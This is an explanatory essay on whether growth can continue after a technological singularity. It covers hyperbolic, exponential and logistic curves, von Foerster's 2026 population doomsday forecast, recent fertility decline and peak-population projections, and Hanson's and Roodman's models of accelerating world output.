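# Can growth continue after a technological singularity, or do civilizations peak early?

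## What a singularity, exponential growth and a peak are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of very fast change caused by machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves. Some people who expect one picture population, output, computing and energy use all growing faster and faster, with no end in sight. Others think technological civilization is close to its peak, and will level off not far above its present state, shrink, or destroy itself. Part of this disagreement is about what will happen, and part comes from people using the words "exponential", "singularity" and "peak" to mean different things.

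### Three growth curves

Let x be the size of something (a population, an economy, a stock of computers) and t the time in years. Growth is exponential when x rises by a constant percentage a year:

dx/dt = gx

Here dx/dt is the amount added per year and g is the growth rate (0.02 for 2%). The doubling time is ln 2 / g, about 35 years at 2%, and it stays the same however large x becomes.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises with size:

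dx/dt = ax^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, ax^ε, which rises as x grows. Solving the equation shows that x becomes infinite at t = 1/(εg₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real population or economy becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The best-known example is Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population, in which the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

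The third curve is the logistic, an S-shape that flattens at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly additions are largest when x reaches half of K, and then shrink.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year. If growth is exponential, it reaches 2.7 after 50 years. If the growth rate rises in proportion to size (ε = 1), the quantity becomes infinite in year 50. The table also shows a logistic curve with g = 2% and a ceiling of 10.

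| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 45 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 100 | 4.5 | 7.4 | meaningless |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second, 6.25 years the third, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. For the first 25 years, though, the three curves are close together and hard to tell apart with rough historical data, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence about which curve growth will follow.

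With the same starting growth rate of 2% but ε = 0.1, x becomes infinite in year 500 instead of year 50. At ε = 0, growth is exponential and x never becomes infinite. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as x grows. Much of the argument over whether a growth explosion can start is about the sign of ε.

### How long until a ceiling?

If exponential growth has a ceiling, the time until it gets there follows in one step. Set the present size times exp(gt) equal to the ceiling, divide, and take logarithms:

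t = ln(ceiling / present size) / g

The time growth takes to reach a ceiling increases only with the logarithm of the ceiling. At 2% a year, a ceiling a thousand times higher adds ln 1,000 / 0.02, or about 345 years, and one a million times higher adds about 690. So the conclusion that 2% growth must end within some centuries can still hold even if an estimate of the physical limit is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

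The growth rate matters much more. At 20% a year the same thousandfold gap closes in 35 years, so a successful growth explosion would bring the ceiling closer in time. (A logistic curve slows down on the way, and the formula then gives, very nearly, the date at which it passes half its ceiling.)

*Energy requirements of the singularity*, an essay that works through the physics, concludes that no quantity with a resource limit can grow exponentially forever, whether the limit is energy, space or the shedding of heat, so growth must eventually slow. On Earth the limit may well be waste heat, since nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat. The formula applies only if a ceiling exists, which is debatable for some quantities, such as the value people place on what an economy produces.

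### What people mean by "singularity"

The same essay lists nine meanings of "singularity", from plain acceleration to infinite progress. The mathematical meaning is the finite-time singularity described above. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word into discussions of history in 1958, when he recalled John von Neumann describing accelerating technology, without giving an equation, as an approach to "some essential singularity" in human affairs.

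The idea that machines would cause the break comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) sketched a programme that starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scales it up to that of a human baby, educates it, and asks it to design a larger and cheaper machine. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine can design better machines, which can design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" to mean this explosion.

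Good's argument doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. If every round takes a year, the growth is exponential. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and the growth has a finite-time singularity. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. The philosopher Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that positive feedback alone is not enough for an explosion. The easiest improvements come first, so intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next step.

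The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the singularity by the limits of prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described it as the point "where our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours will be driving events. He thought such minds could come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

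When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) questioned Vinge about the singularity on the Extropians email list, he reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither point is about growth rates. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this made the concept little more than big changes arriving with superhumans. He had already questioned the link between faster processors and faster progress. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney answered that computing power might matter only past some threshold, which is possible, but the threshold is unknown.

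We can still discuss some aspects of growth beyond Vinge's horizon, because a simple model can hold for the few things it covers. Finney's example is a butterfly, which understands nothing of human life but has a usable model of people as large animals to avoid. Limits on energy and heat are a natural basis for a simple model of growth after a singularity, since they constrain a superhuman mind as much as a human one.

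The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrives at a singularity by extrapolating trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that progress grows exponentially because each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that the growth rate also rises because success attracts more resources. Each method eventually reaches its limits and another takes over, so the overall curve is a chain of S-curves that keeps climbing. This answers the objection that every technology saturates, but only if the next method always arrives in time, which past successions cannot guarantee.

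No point on an exponential curve is special. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years whether it starts in 1900 or 2100, and which part of its graph looks "nearly vertical" depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Kurzweil accepts this, and writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth rates stay finite.

The equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Knowledge of how to build computers raises computing power, and computing power adds to knowledge, which gives an ordinary exponential. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, if the 2% growth rate of the quantity in the table rises by 2% of itself each year, the quantity reaches 5.6 after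 50 years and about 600 after 100, and it remains finite at every date. Kurzweil also derives the hyperbolic case but sets it aside, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and the trends look to him like a double exponential. The objection about finite matter is sound, but it also counts against an endless double exponential, which would only take longer to reach the limit.

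His dates are therefore the years in which a rising line crosses levels that he chose. In the appendix, $1,000 buys computing equal to one human brain around 2023 and to the whole human race around 2049, assuming 10^16 calculations per second for each brain. Both crossings come later if each brain needs 10^19, his figure for a detailed simulation of every neuron, whereas the date of a finite-time singularity does not depend on a chosen threshold.

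Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, a point critics miss as often as enthusiasts do. Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, presents doubling every two years as a supposed route to effectively infinite technology, then objects that this is physically impossible. But fifty years of such doubling multiplies a quantity by about 34 million, a finite amount. Baird's other objection, that nothing guarantees a trend will continue, is stronger.

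### Peaks, plateaus and collapse

"Peak" is just as ambiguous. It can mean peak growth, when the percentage growth rate is highest, or peak level, when the quantity itself is largest. These can be far apart in time. If a growth rate falls steadily from 2% to zero over a century, growth peaks at the start, but the quantity keeps rising until the end, when it is 2.7 times larger. A plateau is a level that stays near its maximum. A collapse is a steep and large fall. Overshoot is growth past what can be sustained, followed by decline. A falling growth rate is evidence that peak growth has passed, but it is not by itself evidence of a collapse.

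Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families by technological capability. In the extinction family, this capability falls to zero and stays there. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds. He thinks this would need a suspiciously well-tuned cause, strong enough to bring down every rebuilt civilization but never strong enough to kill the species. If each cycle carries some chance that humanity will escape the pattern by advancing beyond it, or end it by going extinct, the pattern will almost certainly end, unless that chance shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next.

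In plateau scenarios, humanity stops advancing either at today's level or somewhat higher. Stopping permanently at today's level seems implausible to him, because it would mean that humanity reached its final condition in the middle of unusually rapid change. A higher plateau needs an explanation, and he considers three. Physics does not appear to rule out further progress. Technical difficulty would delay progress rather than stop it if the work can be divided into feasible steps. A decision to stop would have to hold everywhere, permanently. Vinge describes a plateau in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance levels off, and people live in a golden age that is also "an end of progress".

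The remaining family is posthumanity, a condition radically different from today's. A population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years would be enough to qualify.

Bostrom's case against a plateau is fairly strong for the level of technology over many thousands of years, but much weaker for growth. A civilization could reach posthumanity through a long series of feasible steps, each slower than the one before, long after its growth had peaked. Population or energy use could also flatten while capability keeps rising. The reverse is possible too. *Energy requirements of the singularity* describes a future in which people work out most of physics and AI within decades, then spread through space for billions of years, using ever more energy while knowledge never again grows as quickly.

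Writers often describe levels far above the present one with the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. It ranks civilizations by whether they use the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth as sunlight, so a civilization that used all of Earth's sunlight and grew its power use by 2% a year would need the Sun's whole output in a little under 1,100 years. Going from one star to a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would take under 1,300 more years at the same rate. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, too far for even light to cross in that time, so 2% growth has to end before a civilization reaches Type III.

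To tell whether a growth explosion can start, we can look for growth rates that rise with size in world population, world output and AI research. How long an explosion could last depends on the physical limits of computation, the energy a planet can use, and how fast a civilization can expand into space. A civilization might peak early because of depleted resources and pollution, weapons and other new technologies, or a more general cause that would also explain why we see no signs of other civilizations.

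## World population and the singularity forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is a useful first case because estimates of it go back two thousand years and the date of its best-known singularity forecast has passed. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to the estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, based on a UN estimate that the Rhein-Zeitung printed in July 2026.

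### The 1960 equation

The derivation starts from a population N in which births exceed deaths by a fraction a of the population each year:

dN/dt = aN

Biologists often assume that crowding lowers a, because more animals compete for the same food and predators find them more easily. In the simplest case this gives a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

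Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be different because they communicate. Animals that can't coordinate have to compete with each other. People can form coalitions, and if these become large and close-knit enough, the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. Each extra member may then make the coalition better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, so that a rises with N:

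a = a₀N^(1/k)

The exponent 1/k is the ε of the hyperbolic equation in the previous section. Solving for N gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors smallest, gave

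N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula misses the estimates by about 7% on average. It gives a date of 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The error is 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032, which is too wide for the exact day to be meaningful.

Since k is almost 1, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population. The growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before t₀. The actual counts in this table are rounded UN estimates.

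| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite |

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. However, most of the 24 population estimates are for centuries in which large parts of the world had no census. The formula also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. And the fit doesn't test the argument about coalitions, because any mechanism that makes the growth rate proportional to population produces the same curve.

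### The dispute in *Science*

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, including some from critics such as the demographer Ansley Coale. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange, which went on until 1987. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), one objection was that the equation left out practical limits on how fast people can multiply.

Women between 15 and 50 make up about a quarter of humanity. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from late 2022 onwards, so the growth it predicts for the last four years before the singularity is biologically impossible, whatever happens to food supplies or family planning.

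Von Foerster and his coauthors replied in April 1962 with an article whose title contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". A projection is a calculation of what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim that it will continue. This fits the report in Time (1960) that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth leads to. It's a fair defence, although the original paper is less careful and expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations.

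The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby described world population as still ahead of schedule. The table supports this, as the actual population that year was several percent above the formula's prediction.

By then, though, the growth rate had been falling for two decades. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts its peak in the early 1960s, while the historian Alan MacEachern finds that the population began to lag behind the formula only around 1993 (UA.News, *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, 2026). The two dates are compatible because in the early 1960s the population was already above the curve and growing by about 2% a year, while the curve required only about 1.5%. The curve therefore took three decades to overtake the population, and a comparison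 of totals alone would have suggested that the forecast was doing well for thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating.

UA.News also calls the model exponential, which is a big mistake. Exponential growth at the formula's own 1960 rate would have produced about 7.5 billion people by November 2026, which is not far from the real number. (Real growth wasn't exponential either. The rate went above 2% and then fell below 1%, and the average happened to come out at about 1.5%.)

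Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant at whatever level people chose. Nobody wanted shorter lives, so it would have to act on births, and they calculated that the birth rate had to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned that others had suggested heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and women have about 2.2 children on average. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion, but birth rates also fell in many countries that didn't.

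### More people, more ideas, more food

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbolic curve a better theoretical basis. He started from the premise that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can copy their ideas, so technology improves faster.

The other half of the mechanism comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population rises until it uses up any gain in the food supply. Suppose food output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and N the number of people. The exponent α is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Food per person is then A / N^(1−α). If families turn every surplus into more surviving children until food per person is back at subsistence, N has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. And if more people have more ideas, A grows at a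 rate cN, where c is a constant. Putting the two together gives

dN/dt = cN² / (1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1, almost exactly what the 1960 fit found.

Kremer tested the idea on landmasses that lost contact when seas rose at the end of the last ice age. The water cut off Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, and separated Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people everywhere started with similar technology and population densities, the largest landmass had the most people and should have advanced fastest. When Europeans reconnected these places thousands of years later, the order was roughly as predicted. Eurasia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and farms, then Australia and then Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out.

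This is better evidence than another curve fitted to world totals because it compares regions that developed separately, but it covers only five cases. Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain much of the order even if the number of inventors had no effect. And a little bad luck can wipe out the population of a very small island. The test gives Kremer's mechanism moderate support.

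### Why the feedback stopped

The feedback depends on people having more children as their incomes rise, but in the twentieth century they increasingly had fewer, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Before industrialization, up to half of all children died before the age of five, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026). Better food, sanitation and medicine reduced deaths while families were still having many children, so population growth sped up. Births then fell too, as parents moved to cities, expected more of their children to survive, and spent more on educating each one.

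World fertility fell from around five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2 in 2021, according to IHME, a health research institute in Seattle. It has been falling for 60 years in both rich and poor countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026) finds that the gap between the poorest and richest countries has narrowed from three children per woman to less than one. In Kremer's terms, technology kept improving, but the gains raised incomes instead of population.

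The end of the longest hyperbolic trend on record is awkward for both sides of the larger argument. The trend had held for two thousand years, but it depended on a habit that people could change within two generations. It ended because they changed that habit, not because of famine or because the population had reached any physical ceiling.

The essayist Scott Alexander takes this further, arguing that the technological singularity itself was in effect "cancelled" around 1960. If a growing population supplied the ideas behind accelerating economic output, output should stop accelerating when population growth does. Machines such as tractors could replace muscle, but they couldn't invent anything, so extra wealth no longer bought extra inventors. He suggests that the feedback could resume if money can buy machine researchers. Alexander calls his argument very speculative, and an obvious problem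 is that the share of people who work in research has risen a lot since 1960, so the number of researchers kept growing quickly even as population growth slowed. He partly accounts for this by supposing that new ideas have become harder to find.

### When will the population peak?

Population growth peaked more than sixty years ago, but the number of people is still rising. The UN's 2024 revision, which news reports were still using in August 2026, projects a rise from about 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* counts 64 countries and territories past their peak in 2026, while the Rhein-Zeitung reports that 126 will probably keep growing until at least 2054.

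Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a much earlier and lower peak. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they put it at about 9 billion around 2056, after which the population falls "first slowly, then fast". The two economists also think world fertility is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. The population can keep growing for decades after that, because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children.

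Part of the disagreement is over how many babies are born today. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compared registered births with the UN's projections in 37 countries that have more than a million people and nearly complete birth registers. They found about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3%, according to Chip.pl. The gap was 24.1% in Thailand, 33.4% in South Africa and 36.5% in Colombia. For an earlier year, the UN had estimated 705,000 births in Colombia and the national statistical agency counted 510,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*. The comparison is the strongest part of their case because it uses counted births. It doesn't settle the world total, since many of the countries with the highest fertility have poor registers.

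They also use a higher replacement level than the usual 2.1, which applies to rich countries where few children die. The calculation in The Spectator Australia starts with mothers worldwide having about 1.08 boys for every girl, so a woman needs 2.08 children on average to have one daughter. If 94% of girls live long enough to become mothers, replacement takes 2.08 / 0.94, or 2.21 children. The same article puts world fertility at 2.18. The UN's figure is about 2.25, falling to about 2.1 by the late 2040s, according to MixNews' *Рождаемость в мире падает быстрее, чем прогнозирует ООН* (2026). These estimates are so close together that we can't be sure whether world fertility is above or below replacement.

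The peak depends more on what happens next in countries with very low fertility. The UN expects a partial recovery. In South Korea, for example, it projects that fertility will rise from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to 1.30 by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no such rebound in recent data, although South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, to around 0.8, which is weak evidence for the UN's view. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's best guess allows for a small recovery, since some women have only postponed having children. In the concluding remarks that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they expect fertility to settle near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe. They think only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

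Chip.pl points out that the UN's own low-fertility variant peaks at about 8.95 billion around 2053, almost the same as the paper's forecast. The forecast therefore amounts to a claim that the UN should use its low variant as its central one.

Other forecasts mostly fall between the two. A study in *The Lancet*, cited in *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026), projects a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tests whether fertility will rebound over a shorter period, using a model fitted to data up to 2023. Of the 130 countries and territories it compares, 44 had fertility below 1.5 in 2023. The model projects a modest average rise among these 44, but none returns to 1.5 by 2038, whereas the UN projects that nine will. Together with the missing births, this makes a peak below 10.3 billion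 and before the 2080s more likely than not.

A date as early as 2056 is less certain, because nobody has a good explanation for falling fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories and found downward country-specific trends in 219 of them, with none levelling off. They concluded that none of the usual explanations, such as housing costs and smartphones, could account for the pattern. Italy, for example, was already down to 1.2 children per woman in 1995, long before the iPhone. They conjecture that the cause is modernity itself. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, explains this in terms of cost, with modern life making a third child more expensive and childlessness cheap. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control, spreading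 with long delays, may explain more of the decline.

They show that a large fall in fertility doesn't require most people to change their behaviour. In their example, 100 women have 1.8 children on average. Fifteen have none, ten have one, sixty have two, ten have three and five have four. If instead 26 have none, 23 have one, 46 have two, five have three and nobody has four, the average drops to 1.3, although about three-quarters of the women have as many children as before. Small changes in the other direction could raise the average just as quickly. But they argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to replacement, and no country is guaranteed a recovery.

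Unless fertility recovers, the population will not stabilize at a lower level. If fertility stayed at 1.6, IHME's forecast for 2100, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before, and the population would eventually halve roughly every 75 years. At 1.3, it would halve about every 43 years. *Long-term population projections* (2024) finds that the size of any long-run stable population would depend on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement. With fertility at 1.6, each 75-year delay would halve that stable population.

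This is exponential decline, and extrapolating it for centuries is as risky as extrapolating growth was in 1960. For example, if children from large families tend to have large families themselves, those families will make up a growing share of the population and push average family size back up. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could overturn their forecast.

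### Can living standards keep rising with fewer people?

Kremer's argument also works in reverse, since fewer people should have fewer ideas. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones finds that in standard growth models, living standards level off as the population shrinks towards zero.

A simple version of the model shows why. Let A be the stock of ideas, and suppose that income per person rises in proportion to it. A constant share of the N people alive do research, so the growth rate of ideas is

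(dA/dt) / A = cN / A^β

The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. At β = 0 they get no harder.

Now let the population shrink by a constant fraction η each year. Adding up everyone alive in every future year gives a finite total, N₀/η, where N₀ is the present population. For 9 billion people shrinking by 1% a year, that is 900 billion person-years. A fixed share of this is all the research that anyone will ever do, and a finite amount of research produces a finite number of ideas. If g is the growth rate today, income per person ends up higher by a factor of

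exp(g/η) if β = 0, or (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) if β is greater than zero

With g and η both at 1%, income per person rises to 2.7 times its present level if ideas get no harder to find, but to only 1.6 times if β = 3. If the population stays constant, person-years and income both increase without limit, but the growth rate of income falls towards zero if β is above zero. In that case, steady exponential growth requires a growing population.

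In Jones's model, people also choose how many children to have. Parents don't consider that their child's ideas might benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could encourage larger families, but if it waits too long in the model, even the best available policy can leave the population stuck in decline.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the population shrinks forever at a steady rate. It also depends on the share of people in research staying fixed, but that share could rise a lot, because many talented people in poorer countries never get the chance to do research. If the share rose tenfold at once in the example with β = 3, the final level of income would be about 3.1 times today's instead of 1.6. Such increases can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%. Smaller families may also produce better-educated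 researchers, which would raise the final level of income in the same way.

Japan's economy grew by only 0.79% a year from 1991 to 2023, against 2.60% in the United States. Per working-age adult, the figures were 1.33% and 1.73%, according to Chip.pl, so most of the gap came from Japan having fewer workers. This shows that people in a shrinking country can keep getting richer, but it doesn't test Jones's model, because Japan could use ideas from the rest of the world. If the whole world were shrinking, there would be nobody else to borrow from.

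The most important assumption is that only people have ideas. If machines could do research as well as people, the number of researchers would depend on how many machines the economy could build and power, and a falling birth rate would no longer limit it.

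## World economic output, its long acceleration and its slower growth since the 1960s

Population stopped accelerating when better technology began to raise incomes instead of family sizes. World output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, depends on both the number of people and their incomes, so it could have kept accelerating after population growth slowed. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compiled a series in which output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output doubled between 15 and 16 times over that period. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each, and the latest took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

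Over the whole period, world economic output grew much faster than exponentially. The main dispute is whether growth sped up continuously or in a few jumps, and whether it will speed up again.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a handful of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. In the simplest version he added the curves together:

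x(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is a doubling time, and each c sets that curve's starting size. The slowest curve starts as the largest and dominates for a long time. A faster curve is there from the start but is too small to notice until it overtakes the slower one. Hanson's example is farming, which seems to have grown alongside hunting for several thousand years before it made up most of the economy.

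The average error was 1.8% with four exponential curves and 10% with the best single hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only three.

Hanson preferred a version with three curves, combined by a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It gave these results:

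| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 |

(The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.)

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. This estimate comes from three past transitions and depends on the choice of model, although Hanson called it remarkably precise. The four-curve version gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

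To date the transition, Hanson assumed that industry will last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did. His preferred model gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he expected the new mode within about seventy years, with a doubling time of one to two weeks. In the revised paper, he writes more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century.

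Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the dates are less reliable than the growth rates.

The growth rates have since become doubtful too. In the preferred model, industry's own growth rate is about 11% a year, and in 2020 industry contributes as much as the older modes combined. Total growth is then the average of industry's rate and the older modes' combined rate, or about 5.5%, but output in Roodman's series grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

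Hanson explains the jumps by suggesting that a new way of growing may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can start. He accepts that the economy may already be near fundamental limits, with no faster mode available. If a faster mode does arrive, it will be short. Even with a comparatively slow doubling time of two years, the economy would double twenty times in forty years, more than in any earlier mode.

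### Roodman's noisy hyperbola

Roodman used one equation for the whole period. In simplified form it is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, and s, B and δ are constants. B has the same role as ε in the hyperbolic equation, so growth tends to accelerate if B is above zero.

The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last, because a shock that raises output also raises later growth. If someone had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, every later invention might have come sooner. Roodman used mathematics from stock option pricing to calculate how likely each level of output was, given the previous one, and chose the constants that made the historical series most probable.

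His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. If the equation is right, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Because the equation may be wrong, this figure doesn't measure how likely an explosion really is.

The projected dates depend on the data used. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the estimate, also reports fits that give 2041 and 2060. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding 19 years of data made the projected explosion 16 years later, which is a reason to doubt the forecast.

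The formula for a finite-time singularity shows why. Without shocks, it puts the singularity 1/(Bg₀) years after the starting date. For output to become infinite in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%. Starting from the actual rate of about 3.7%, the same kind of curve would become infinite around 2069.

Roodman tested the fit by predicting each value from the earlier ones alone. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories he simulated from data up to 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and those since 1990 have all been low relative to the predictions. Vinding objects in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the fit has been getting worse since 1980. This objection is strong because these decades are the best measured in the series and the closest to the forecast.

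Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because real inventions take time to spread, while in his equation they spread instantly. He thinks output could still become enormous if the old pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, but it could also crash. In one simulation, he let the economy use up natural resources faster than they regrow, and output shot up and then fell to almost nothing. He chose the depletion rate for illustration, so the run isn't a forecast, but it shows that a model of accelerating growth can also end in overshoot.

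### Can the ancient data decide between them?

Nobody measured world output before modern times. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied an estimated population of four million by $400 per person a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. For most dates between then and 1500, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. The early output figures are therefore based mostly on the population record and add little independent evidence.

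That record is poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the estimates behind the hyperbolic reading, including those in Kremer's 1993 paper. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a single rise in the growth rate around the time of the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola. When he fitted the population data up to 1700, the exponent was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth.

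Roodman checked the effect of bad data by raising or lowering all his figures, the oldest ones by the most. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this method shifts neighbouring estimates in the same direction, so it doesn't test for errors that make one estimate too high and the next too low, which matter more for growth rates.

In his exchange with Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for accelerating growth before 1500 could disappear if the population estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of about two. If the population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if it only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100 for the earlier period,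 which is plausible.

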